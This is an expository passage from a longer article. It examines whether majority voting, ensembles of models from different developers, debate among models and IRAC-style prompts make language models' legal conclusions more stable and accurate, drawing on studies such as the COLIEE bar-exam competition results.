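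Real sets of questions mix ones the model usually gets right with ones it usually gets wrong. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested an open OpenAI model by having it check programming work against yes-or-no criteria, nine times each. The model was usually wrong on 19.8% of the criteria. On those, single answers were right 10.5% of the time, majority votes of three 6.5%, and majority votes of nine never. The last figure is true by definition, because the paper sorted the criteria by the same nine answers. But the mix explains why accuracy over a whole set can rise with the first few votes and then fall. Most of the gains on questions the model usually gets right come early, while accuracy on the others keeps falling with more votes.

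*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often majority voting hurts on hard questions. The study used all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test in graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics, and drew 64 answers to each question from each of two small models at temperature 0.7. A 64-answer vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on questions where voting helped were larger than the losses where it hurt.

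The headline percentages sound worse than they are because they count every decline equally. A question on which accuracy fell from 5% to zero counts the same as one on which it fell 47 points. Both models were also weak for this test. Llama barely beat the 25% that guessing would give, and when a model is usually wrong, its majority answer usually will be too. Bahuguna tried three reasoning models as well, but could not repeat the experiment on hosted services within his budget. Still, anyone who doesn't know in advance which questions the model gets wrong can expect a small average gain from voting, though voting will also make the errors on particular questions permanent.

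*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested several ways of overruling a majority answer, using 150 competition mathematics questions and three open reasoning models. Majority votes over 16 responses were right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases, so picking a different answer from the same batch could not have fixed most errors. Eight further attempts by the same model rarely agreed on a different answer. Having the model write programs and running them worked better. When at least six of eight programs had to agree before overriding the vote, they corrected 2.6 errors per 100 cases and introduced none. Legal arguments cannot be tested by running them in a comparable way. In a two-party dispute, the correct answer is always one of two names, but if every sampled analysis favours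 the wrong party, more analyses from the same model are unlikely to supply the missing argument.

### Tests on the law school entrance exam and on contracts

Majority voting helps stronger models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on the Law School Admission Test, which US law schools use to select students. The exam tests logic and reading comprehension and requires no legal knowledge. Each question has five options and one official answer. Ku collected five answers per question on 1,037 questions from past tests, and separately ran each model once with a minimal prompt. The first column below gives the accuracy of that separate run.

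| Model | Separate single run | First of five answers | Vote of five | All five the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 92.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 88.9% |
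| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 44.6% |

Ku compares the vote with the first of the five answers and finds gains of 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points for the six larger models, too small to matter in practice. For four of them, the separate run came within 0.2 points of the vote. The two small models gained four or five points, but voting changed many of their answers in both directions. On the 7B model, it corrected 98 wrong first answers and made 58 right ones wrong.

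Ku's explanation is that a strong model typically picks the same wrong answer all five times on the questions it misses. This can't fully explain GPT-5's results, since voting corrected 18 of its roughly 28 wrong first answers, but it fits the ten or so questions that GPT-5 still got wrong. On the most recent public test, which has 77 questions and appeared after the models' training data ended, voting corrected at most two answers for any of the six larger models.

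The study also compared three prompts: a bare request for the answer, an expert persona with a prescribed method of analysis, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. On the 1,037 questions, the larger models' accuracy varied by 0.8 points or less between prompts. Shuffling the options changed their accuracy by at most 0.3 points, though some individual answers changed. QwQ-32B scored 93.2% in both orders, but 32 questions went from right to wrong and 32 from wrong to right. GPT-5 changed on only five questions. These results are reassuring, but the questions were written to have one defensible answer, and the models nearly always found it.

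Contracts are closer to legal work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a confidentiality agreement supports a statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and scored the answers against existing human labels. They tested voting on four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On 30 contracts with one statement each, a vote of three identical requests changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.4 percentage points. Gemini gave the same answer to all 12 identical requests on every contract, so voting could not change its answers. The researchers also took votes across requests that differed in which other statements the model saw and which answers it had to give. The changes ranged from +0.2 to +1.1 points on those 30 contracts and from −1.0 to +0.4 on 93 others. Every margin of error included zero.

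Nobody appears to have published a test of majority voting on contested legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 20 answers to each of their 500 questions but do not report majority-vote results. For Claude 3.5, voting could have changed the outcome only on the 53 questions where the 20 answers differed. If 11 of the 20 answers named the court's winner on every one of those questions, voting would raise the score on them from 55% to 100%, adding 53 × 0.45 ÷ 500, or 4.8 percentage points, to the overall score. If 11 of the 20 named the court's loser each time, voting would lower the overall score by the same amount. Claude's agreement with the courts would therefore be somewhere between 48% and 58%. Voting could have made its conclusions on those 53 questions much steadier without making it much better at predicting court decisions.

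### Voting over wordings and party order

Repeating the same prompt shows only how much the answers to that prompt vary. If its wording or order favours one party, every call has the same bias, and voting magnifies it.

Suppose two law firms use the two wordings from the earlier example as their templates, one favouring party 2 in 60% of calls and the other favouring party 1 in 60%. If each firm asks once, they get opposite conclusions 52% of the time. If each firm asks 21 times and takes the majority answer, that answer is the party its template favours 83% of the time, and the firms disagree 71% of the time. Like temperature 0, voting makes each firm's own conclusions more consistent but increases disagreement between the firms.

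In practice, voting may still improve agreement across different inputs, though by less than it improves agreement across repeated runs of the same input. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) gave AI agents the same tasks in different languages and compared the tools they used. In its two comparisons, taking the majority vote of five runs raised agreement between runs in the same language by 0.078 and 0.071, and agreement between languages by 0.052 and 0.053.

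The remedy is to vary the input within the vote, which for party order means listing party 1 first in half the calls and party 2 first in the other half. A model might name party 2 in 80% of calls when party 2 is listed first and in 30% when it is listed second. A majority vote of 21 calls would then return party 2 almost every time if party 2 were always first, and party 1 about 97% of the time if party 1 were always first. Twenty calls divided equally between the orders would split about 11 to 9, and the lawyer could see that the order made most of the difference. A balanced vote may end in a tie. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, Qwen's ties nearly always came from picking whichever answer appeared first, and repeating the same balanced set of calls would not have resolved them.

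Changing the order of the options between votes reveals much more instability than repeating the same request for some models, but only slightly more for others. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared eight identical requests with eight orders of the options on 1,700 multiple-choice questions, 500 of them from law exams. It tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses directly among listed options, along with imitations of Jev and six general language models. One imitation chose the same option in all eight identical requests on every question, but when the order changed, it lost 23% of the answers it had initially got right. For the general models, the share of questions with changed answers was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with reordering than with repetition, so repetition alone would have revealed most of their variation.

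On about 21% of the law exam questions, Jev switched between only wrong options as the order changed, so a majority vote could not produce the right answer. These questions had up to 32 options, so the rate should not be applied to disputes between two parties.

Wording is harder to balance than order, because two parties can be presented in only two orders but a question can be worded in any number of ways. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of the same grading instructions, which human reviewers had judged to describe much the same task. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Repeated runs with identical instructions scored 0.89. Across the reworded instructions, the models averaged 0.40 when the results were broken down by task, and 0.24 overall. People working from the same reworded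 instructions scored 0.80. No version was reliably the best, which is a reason to combine several prompts rather than search for an ideal one.

Combining wordings does not guarantee better answers, though. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, explains that repeating one prompt reduces random error but not that prompt's bias. Using several prompts also averages their biases, and the average may be worse than the original prompt's bias. For example, if Purushothama and colleagues' double-negative questions were added to a vote, a model that has trouble with them would add votes for the wrong side for reasons unrelated to the policy. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the legal test, for instance by replacing "reasonable" with "sensible" in a test that courts have defined, so a lawyer would have to check each version.

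In an early comparison by Wang and colleagues, repeating one prompt improved accuracy more than varying the prompt. On school mathematics with Google's LaMDA model, a vote over 40 sampled answers to one prompt raised accuracy from 17.1% to 27.7%, while a vote over three sets of worked examples in the prompt reached only 18.6%, and a vote over 40 orderings of the examples reached 19.2%. But each of the varied prompts got a single answer with sampling switched off, so the comparison tested varied reasoning against varied prompts, not the two combined. A legal vote can combine them in 20 calls, the same number as in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's test, by using five checked wordings, two party orders and two sampled answers for each combination.

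### Cost and early stopping

Taking the majority of 21 answers costs about 21 times as much as getting one answer, but this is still cheap for short tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' test, three identical calls to GPT-5.6-Terra cost just under one cent per decision, while three varied requests cost two cents because some asked for more output. Long legal analyses cost more, though the bill for a single disputed case would still be small compared with an hour of a lawyer's time. The cost matters more to an agency with thousands of files. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 5 or 10 answers, since most of the gain comes from the first answers.

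A planned vote of 21 can stop once one party has 11 votes, because the result can no longer change. If p is 0.7, this takes about 16 calls on average. Other rules stop sooner but risk a different winner from the full vote. Bahuguna drew 8 answers, stopped if at least three quarters agreed, and otherwise went on to a vote of 64. For his two models, this used 63% and 71% of the samples that full voting would have needed, with accuracy within 0.15 percentage points of full voting. The rule did not identify the questions on which voting does harm. For reworded prompts, Subasic and colleagues report a selective method that achieves 86% of the robustness of combining all five versions, at about twice the cost of a single call instead of five times.

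Anyone who plans to stop early should set the stopping rule before the first call. An advocate who watches the tally and can stop whenever she likes has a 43% chance of seeing party 1 lead at some point, even when the model favours party 2 in 70% of its answers. The order of the calls also matters, because if the first 11 all use the same template and list the same party first, voting can end before any call lists the other party first.

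## Does combining different models help?

Majority voting over one model's answers cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. An ensemble combines votes from several models, or from models with different prompts, in the hope that they will make different mistakes.

### How errors cancel

Suppose three models analyze a statute with an exception near the end. If one omits the exception and the other two apply it, a majority vote corrects the mistake.

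Voting can steady a conclusion in the same way. If one of three models sometimes favours one party and sometimes the other, the panel's conclusion still never changes as long as the other two always agree. When those two are split, the unstable model's answer decides the outcome, so the panel is as unstable as that model. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that most instability is specific to one model, which supports using ensembles, but they did not report what a vote of their three models would have produced.

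The gain in accuracy from combining models depends on how much their errors overlap. The table below covers models that each answer 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. In the first column, their errors are independent. In the second, every model gets the same 10 trick questions wrong, and each model's other 10 errors fall independently among the remaining 90 questions.

| Number of models voting | Independent errors | 10 shared errors |
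|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Even a thousand models of the second kind would not score above 90%, because they would all give the wrong answer on the ten trap questions.

The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. For models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ,

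chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If their errors were independent, two of the models in the example would both be wrong on 4% of questions. The traps raise the correlation between their errors to 0.44, and both models are then wrong on 11% of questions.

### How much real models' errors overlap

The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that their answers are independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the second, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different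 companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In a two-party dispute there is only one wrong answer, so what matters is whether the models miss the same questions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven companies. The models read pairs of short texts and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human readers counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

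effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where k is the number of models. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and no number of further models with the same correlation would raise the figure above 2.6.

The panel of nine models answered 72.0% of the questions correctly, and its best member answered 71.8% correctly. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the single model, because nobody knows which member is best until someone has marked the answers. Kohli also deliberately included many questions on which the human readers disagreed, so some of the answers marked wrong are defensible minority readings.

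Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the options left the correlation almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. In a separate test, where the models picked the better of two answers, all nine favored the one labelled A although they were instructed not to. Voting cannot cancel a bias that all the models share, so an ensemble needs a balanced party order as much as a single model does.

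Combining models from different families (model lines from different developers) does little to reduce shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied 15 open models from five families. They trained simple classifiers to read from each model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, and Gorbett and colleagues conclude that each model's accuracy matters more than its family.

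Correlations between pairs also understate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a set of mathematics problems. All 67 missed the same 5.2% of problems, about twice the rate that the pairwise correlations predicted, and no vote among them can be right on those problems. On a mix of general tests with 15 models, the best single model scored 92.3%. Choosing a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised the score to 96.7%, but four programs that chose which model to trust on each question achieved almost none of that possible gain. Combining models rarely beat the best single one, and the gains came from models that failed on different questions.

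### The Durham team's entries in COLIEE 2026

The best legal result for an ensemble comes from COLIEE, the annual Competition on Legal Information Extraction and Entailment. In Task 4, a system receives a statement from the Japanese bar exam and the relevant articles of the Civil Code, and must decide whether the statement follows from those articles. For example, Article 9 makes the legal acts of an adult under guardianship voidable, except for purchases of daily necessities, so the statement that the guardian may cancel such a purchase is wrong.

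In *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026) of Durham University combined the votes of nine model-and-prompt pairs, built from six models in the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families. On 258 questions from three earlier exams, the pairs scored between 80.2% and 84.9% individually and 91.9% by combined vote. The team submitted that vote and two extensions of it.

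| System | 258 earlier questions | 82 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single voter | 84.9% | no figure |
| Nine equal votes | 91.9% | 77 right (93.9%) |
| Seven direct votes and two from a review | 92.6% | 79 right (96.3%) |
| Vote of three ensembles | 93.0% | 79 right (96.3%) |

In the second system, three of the models used more detailed prompts to re-examine any question where the first vote had a margin of at most one. Their majority answer added one vote, and if they were unanimous, it added another. The third system, which took a majority vote of three ensembles including the second system, won first place among 33 submissions from 11 teams.

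The team examined 4,825 written analyses by five of the models to see why voting worked. DeepSeek-R1 tended to bring in Civil Code articles that were not in the prompt, and did so in 19% of its wrong analyses. Qwen3-235B failed to mention a negation in the article in 56% of its wrong analyses, compared with 26% for DeepSeek-R1. Llama-3.3 leaned toward "yes", while the others leaned toward "no". The team found these patterns by keyword search, so the percentages are rough, but they show that the models failed in different ways.

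The voters' errors still overlapped a good deal. Two voters from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, and two from the same family on 11.4%. Each question had only two possible answers, so exactly one voter was wrong in each disagreement. With the voters' average error rate of 17%, these figures imply error correlations of about 0.38 between families, almost the same as in Kohli's panel, and 0.59 within them. Nine voters of this accuracy would have scored about 99% if their errors had been independent, but the Durham vote scored 91.9%. It probably gained so much more than Kohli's because its members were nearly equal in accuracy, so weak models did not hold back a strong one.

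The team attributes 4.7 points of the gain to mixing model families, because the best ensemble built from one model with three prompts scored 87.2%. But that ensemble had only three votes, while the mixed ensemble had nine and the team's best smaller one had five, so some of the difference may come from having more votes. The validation scores are also somewhat inflated, since the team chose the nine voters by trying every combination on the same 258 questions.

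The test questions were new to the system, but there were only 82 of them, and the winner beat the runner-up by one question. A score of 79 out of 82 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 90% to 99%. The paper also does not give the voters' individual scores on the test, so it does not show that the ensemble beat its best member there. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a vote over three answers from a single smaller model, Qwen3-32B, got 78 of the 82 right. The same method scored only about 87% on each of the two previous exams, so the 2026 questions may have been easier.

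Two of the winning system's three errors came from voters that misread a clause beginning "provided that" as cancelling the main rule. In the third, the nine voters overlooked the difference between "all" and "any" and unanimously chose the wrong answer.

### When the system has to find the articles

Task 3 used the same 82 questions, but the system had to find the relevant articles itself. Durham's official entries used a single older model and scored at most 79.3%. After the competition, the team gave the retrieved articles to the nine voters, which got 71 questions right (86.6%), six fewer than when the organisers supplied the correct articles. One of the nine, Qwen3-235B with a prompt that prescribes the order of legal analysis, got 75 right on its own (91.5%).

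Missing articles explain little of the drop, because the search found all the correct articles for 78 of the 82 questions. Alshehri and colleagues attribute the drop to the irrelevant articles retrieved with them, which they say led the weaker models to make errors. Qwen3-235B held three of the nine votes, so the other six could outvote it. The difference is only four questions, and the team picked out the stronger model after seeing the correct answers. Even so, a lawyer's question is more like Task 3 than Task 4, because lawyers aren't given exactly the right articles in advance.

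Durham's other entries gained little or nothing from combining models. In Task 2, which asks for the paragraphs of a case that support a given decision, a vote of three models scored 0.555 out of 1, and the best of the three alone scored 0.549. In Task 1, which asks for the earlier cases that a judgment cites, combining two versions of the same ranking program scored 0.314, the same as the better version alone.

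A year earlier, the NOWJ team made a more direct comparison, described in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The team submitted one Task 4 run by a Qwen model and two runs that took the majority answer of Qwen, Llama and Mixtral. The single-model run and one of the voting runs used worked examples in the prompt, while the other voting run used none. All three got 54 questions right (74.0%). Voting may have changed some answers, but it didn't improve the score. The winning team that year got 66 right.

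*NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (Ngo, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for the 2026 entries in Task 3. DeepSeek-R1 got 73 of 82 questions right with one prompt, and also with a majority vote over three prompts. A run with a different model and a better ranking of the retrieved articles got 78 right.

NOWJ did better with ensembles in Task 2. In 2026, a run combining two models scored 0.443, against 0.403 and 0.374 for the models alone. According to the paper, the combined run kept a paragraph only if both models chose it. That rule cannot find more of the correct paragraphs than either model finds alone, yet the combined run found 32% of them, compared with 28% and 25% for the single models. Something else must have differed between the runs, so the gain may not come from combining the models.

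### Giving better models more weight

A natural response to the Task 3 result is to give stronger models' votes more weight. If models err independently, the most accurate rule weights each model's vote by log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote three models that are right 65% of the time and get 0.62 each.

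Weighting the votes this way would not have helped the Durham ensemble. Its voters performed almost equally well on the earlier Task 4 questions, so their weights would have ranged only from 1.40 to 1.73, and the six weaker votes would still have outweighed Qwen3-235B's three. The weights must also come from questions like those the system will be used on, and in law few such questions have agreed answers.

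In practice, weighting the models' votes has helped little. Weighting by accuracy raised Kohli's panel from 72.0% to 72.2% on the first set of questions and made no difference on the other sets. The Durham team tried five programs that learn how to combine the votes. These scored between 85.3% and 90.3%, while counting the votes equally scored 91.9%. The team thinks 258 questions are too few for the programs to learn from.

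### Models that discuss before voting

A majority vote can't help when only one model in a panel of three identifies a relevant exception. Discussion might help, because the other models can then take the exception into account. But discussion may also lead the models to conform. If the second and third models simply adopt the first one's conclusion, the panel is exactly as accurate as the first model alone, and the agreement adds no evidence that the conclusion is correct.

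*L-MAD* tested discussion among three copies of one model, each with a different expert persona, on bar exam questions from three years of COLIEE. The copies read one another's arguments and either kept discussing until they agreed or voted after a set number of rounds. The scores are averages over the three exams.

| Model | Single answer | Vote without discussion | Discussion until agreement | Discussion, then vote |
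|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% | 73.1% | 64.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% | 90.0% | 88.6% | 85.2% |

Discussion raised the scores of the two middling models by up to eight points and lowered those of the weakest and the strongest. The transcripts suggest that weak models endorse one another's mistakes. In further tests with Qwen3-8B, adding participants raised accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion lowered it. In 18 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between repeated runs with discussion than with single answers. With only three runs each, this measure is rough, but it suggests that discussion can make conclusions less stable, perhaps because a small early difference affects the later arguments.

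In another design, a separate model reads the debate and decides the answer. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) reports that such a judge improved accuracy on general multiple-choice questions, especially for small models, but helped less on legal tasks and with stronger debaters.

Models can also change their answers too rarely. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026), twelve copies of a model played the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Seventeen of 18 runs ended without a verdict. GPT-4o's jurors changed about one vote per run, whether or not they were told to keep an open mind. Llama 4 Scout's changed an average of two without that instruction and six with it. The prompts gave each juror a personality, and in most runs a starting vote, so the models may have been staying in character. Together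 with the exam results, the experiment suggests that whether models conform or keep their positions depends heavily on the model and the instructions, which makes discussion an unreliable way to stabilize a conclusion.

### Cases without an answer key

Combining models can help with bar exam questions, which have official answers, because a model that gets one wrong has usually misread something that another model can catch. In the appeals Blair-Stanek and Van Durme studied, the models argued both conclusions soundly, so an ensemble has no misreading to correct and only counts how many models favor each conclusion.

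The three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of calls but with the court on only about half. If the court's decisions are treated as correct, the models' errors have correlations of 0.41 to 0.58, so the three models are worth about 1.5 independent votes. Their unanimous verdicts are hardly more reliable than a single model's. With two parties, at least one pair of models always agrees, and all three pairs agree when the verdict is unanimous, so the share of unanimous verdicts is (0.79 + 0.72 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ 2, or about 60%. Given how often each model sided with the court, between 42% and 57% of those unanimous verdicts can have matched its decision, so full agreement among the models reveals almost nothing about who won.

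Durham's entry in COLIEE's pilot task provides some evidence from real judgments. The team predicted the outcomes of 803 Japanese tort cases with small models trained on 6,508 earlier ones. A single model predicted 70.9% of the verdicts correctly. Combining five models to judge the parties' individual claims left accuracy about the same, at 70.5%. Accuracy rose to 73.3% only when the team added a step that worked out the verdict from the predicted success of both sides' claims, so the improvement came from modelling how claims decide a case rather than from combining models.

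A panel can also be designed to disagree. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal in 500 invented criminal cases. Each case received 960 separate decisions, across different defendants and versions with and without a defendant's statement. The most common verdict received 64.5% of the decisions on average, and only three cases were unanimous. These jurors were far more divided than the models in the appeals study, though they also had more than two verdicts to choose from. Their assigned ideology strongly affected how severe their verdicts were, so whoever writes the juror profiles can influence the result.

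Replacing one model in a panel can reverse a close vote, so an advocate can try several panels, just as she can try several seeds, and report only the one that favours her client.

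## Does a fixed order of legal reasoning steady the answer?

Votes and ensembles count the conclusions of analyses that may each proceed differently. Another approach makes every analysis follow the same steps, in the hope that runs which ask the same questions in the same order will reach the same conclusion. The usual template is IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion), which American law students learn. A lawyer identifies the legal question, states the governing rule, applies it to the facts and draws the conclusion. *LegalBench* (2023) points out that not all legal work fits this framework neatly. Working out what a contract clause permits, for example, is partly interpretation.

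### One problem, step by step

*Chain of Logic* (Servantez, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) uses a short problem about personal jurisdiction, a court's authority over a particular defendant. Dustin lives in Arizona and repairs computers in California, Oregon and Washington. On his way to a job in Washington, he has a car crash in Oregon with Laura, a Texan, who sues him in Oregon. Under the problem's simplified rule, a state has jurisdiction over a defendant if he is domiciled there, or if he has sufficient contacts with the state and the claim arises out of those contacts.

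The simplest IRAC prompt gives the model the rule, the facts and the question, and adds one line: "Approach: Issue, rule, application, conclusion." An analysis in that order would go like this:

1. Issue: does Oregon have personal jurisdiction over Dustin?
2. Rule: he must be domiciled in Oregon, or have sufficient contacts there that gave rise to the claim.
3. Application: he lives in Arizona, so he is not domiciled in Oregon. He repairs computers in Oregon, so he has contacts there. The claim does, or does not, arise out of those contacts.
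4. Conclusion: Oregon has jurisdiction if the claim arises out of the contacts, and otherwise does not.

Two runs can agree on everything up to the last sentence of step 3 and then reach different conclusions. Dustin was driving for the business that gives him contacts with Oregon, but to a job in another state. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, GPT-3.5 called the crash unrelated to the repair business and found no jurisdiction. With a more detailed prompt, it reasoned that the crash had happened in Oregon and found jurisdiction. IRAC leads both analyses to the question of whether the claim "arises out of" the contacts, but it does not specify how close the connection must be.

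In the Colorado records case, too, the runs reached the same test but differed on whether the state had met it.

### Testing each element separately

The detailed prompt in the Dustin example is Chain of Logic, which splits a rule into its elements. The model labels the rule, the facts and the issue, then lists the elements: domicile (A), sufficient contacts (B) and a claim arising out of those contacts (C). It writes the rule as a logical expression, "A or (B and C)", answers a question about each element, and puts the answers into the expression. For Dustin, this gives "false or (true and true)", which is true. The model does all this in a single response after seeing one worked example about a different rule.

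Writing out the expression makes mistakes of logic less likely. With other prompts, GPT-4 sometimes skipped an element. In one case it correctly found that the defendant lived in the state, which was enough for jurisdiction, but still concluded that there was no jurisdiction. The method leaves the finding on each element as uncertain as before, however. If the model answers yes on C in 70% of runs and gives the same answers on A and B every time, it will find jurisdiction in 70% of runs.

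Splitting a rule into elements can also show how small uncertainties compound. Suppose a claim needs three elements, and the model finds each one in 80% of runs, independently of the others. It finds all three in only 0.8³, or 51%, of runs, so the conclusion is close to a coin toss although each finding is fairly stable. A majority vote over 21 complete analyses would favour the claimant 54% of the time, while separate 21-run votes on each element would find all three 99.7% of the time. Voting by element makes the conclusion far more stable, but the claimant then nearly always wins, even though about half of the complete analyses reject the claim.

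### What the tests found

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2022), in *Legal Prompting*, made the original case for IRAC. They reported that prompts based on legal reasoning techniques gave their best results on the Japanese bar exam questions used in COLIEE. Their accuracy was 81.5% on the 2021 test and 74.3% on the 2022 test, compared with previous bests of 70.4% and 67.9%. But the earlier results came from different systems, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt.

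In a follow-up with GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks* (Yu, Quartey and Schilder, 2023), the model's reported accuracy amounts to 58 of the 81 questions from 2021 with a plain prompt, 59 with "Let's think step by step" and 61 with IRAC. On the 109 questions from 2022, it got 77 right with IRAC and 82 with "Let's think step by step". Changing a few words of the plain prompt had moved an older model's score between 57 and 60 on the 2021 questions, so IRAC's gain of three questions over the plain prompt is no larger than the effect of ordinary rewording. With the best of the study's nine legal formulas, which adds explanation and counterarguments, the model got 65 of the 2021 questions right, but two other formulas did better on the 2022 questions. *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*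 (2023) criticises the 2022 study for scoring only the final answers and not the analyses behind them.

Servantez and colleagues compared several prompts on problems with simplified rules. Besides the one-line IRAC prompt, they tested a legal syllogism prompt, which tells the model to treat the law as the major premise and the facts as the minor premise. The table shows accuracy at temperature 0, averaged over three rules.

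| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.3% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 60.8% |
| IRAC in one line | 57.2% | 90.6% | 65.3% | 62.8% |
| Legal syllogism | 75.5% | 90.1% | 58.4% | 52.2% |
| Chain of Logic | 87.0% | 92.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |

Naming a legal method did not help GPT-4 and often hurt the weaker models. Chain of Logic had the best average for every model, but it helped most where the rule required arithmetic. For example, federal courts can hear certain disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. On one set of these problems, where the model had to add up several claims, GPT-3.5 scored 36 percentage points higher with Chain of Logic than with the plain prompt. On a set of 54 loan clauses, GPT-4 got every answer right with the plain prompt but four wrong with Chain of Logic.

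Newer models gain little from IRAC. In their study of debating models, Nguyen and colleagues also ran a plain prompt and an IRAC prompt three times each on three years of COLIEE questions. The figure after each score is the standard deviation over the three runs, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain prompt | IRAC prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.9% ± 0.2 | 73.1% ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6% ± 1.2 | 82.7% ± 1.1 |
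| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% ± 1.4 | 80.7% ± 0.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2% ± 0.8 | 88.7% ± 1.5 |

IRAC made the total score steadier for one model and less steady for another, and hardly affected the other two. The spread in total scores is the closest any of the IRAC tests comes to measuring stability, but it is a poor substitute for a flip rate, because individual answers can change while the total stays the same.

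The Durham team's figures look much the same. On their 258 earlier questions, Alshehri and colleagues got one more right answer from Qwen3-235B with IRAC than with their standard prompt, which already lists five things to check. Llama-3.3-70B got one more right answer with a strict six-step procedure than when asked only for the conclusion. An IRAC prompt scored 91.5% on Task 3, but the model had changed as well as the prompt. On the law school entrance exam, a prescribed method of analysis made almost no difference to the larger models.

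Rigid steps can also sharply reduce accuracy. Ngo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 on the 2026 Task 4 questions with two prompts. With twelve worked examples in the prompt, the model got 72 of 82 right. The other prompt had no examples but set out five steps, from identifying cross-references to a final conclusion, with strict warnings against logical leaps, and the model got 41 right. On three earlier exams, the two prompts had scored within about three points of each other. The team suspects that the warnings made the model default to "incorrect". Half of the 82 statements were true, so a system that always answered "incorrect" would have been perfectly stable and also scored 41.

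Training a small model on IRAC may help it more than prompting it to use IRAC. *Unlocking LLM Legal Reasoning with IRAC-Constrained Chain-of-Thought* reports training Qwen2.5-7B on IRAC analyses written by a stronger model, then rewarding it for keeping to the structure. Accuracy on bar exam questions rose from 47.9% to 58.1%, which the paper attributes to IRAC rather than to step-by-step reasoning in general. This result, too, concerns accuracy rather than whether the model gives the same answer each time it is asked.

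### Whether the analysis produces the conclusion

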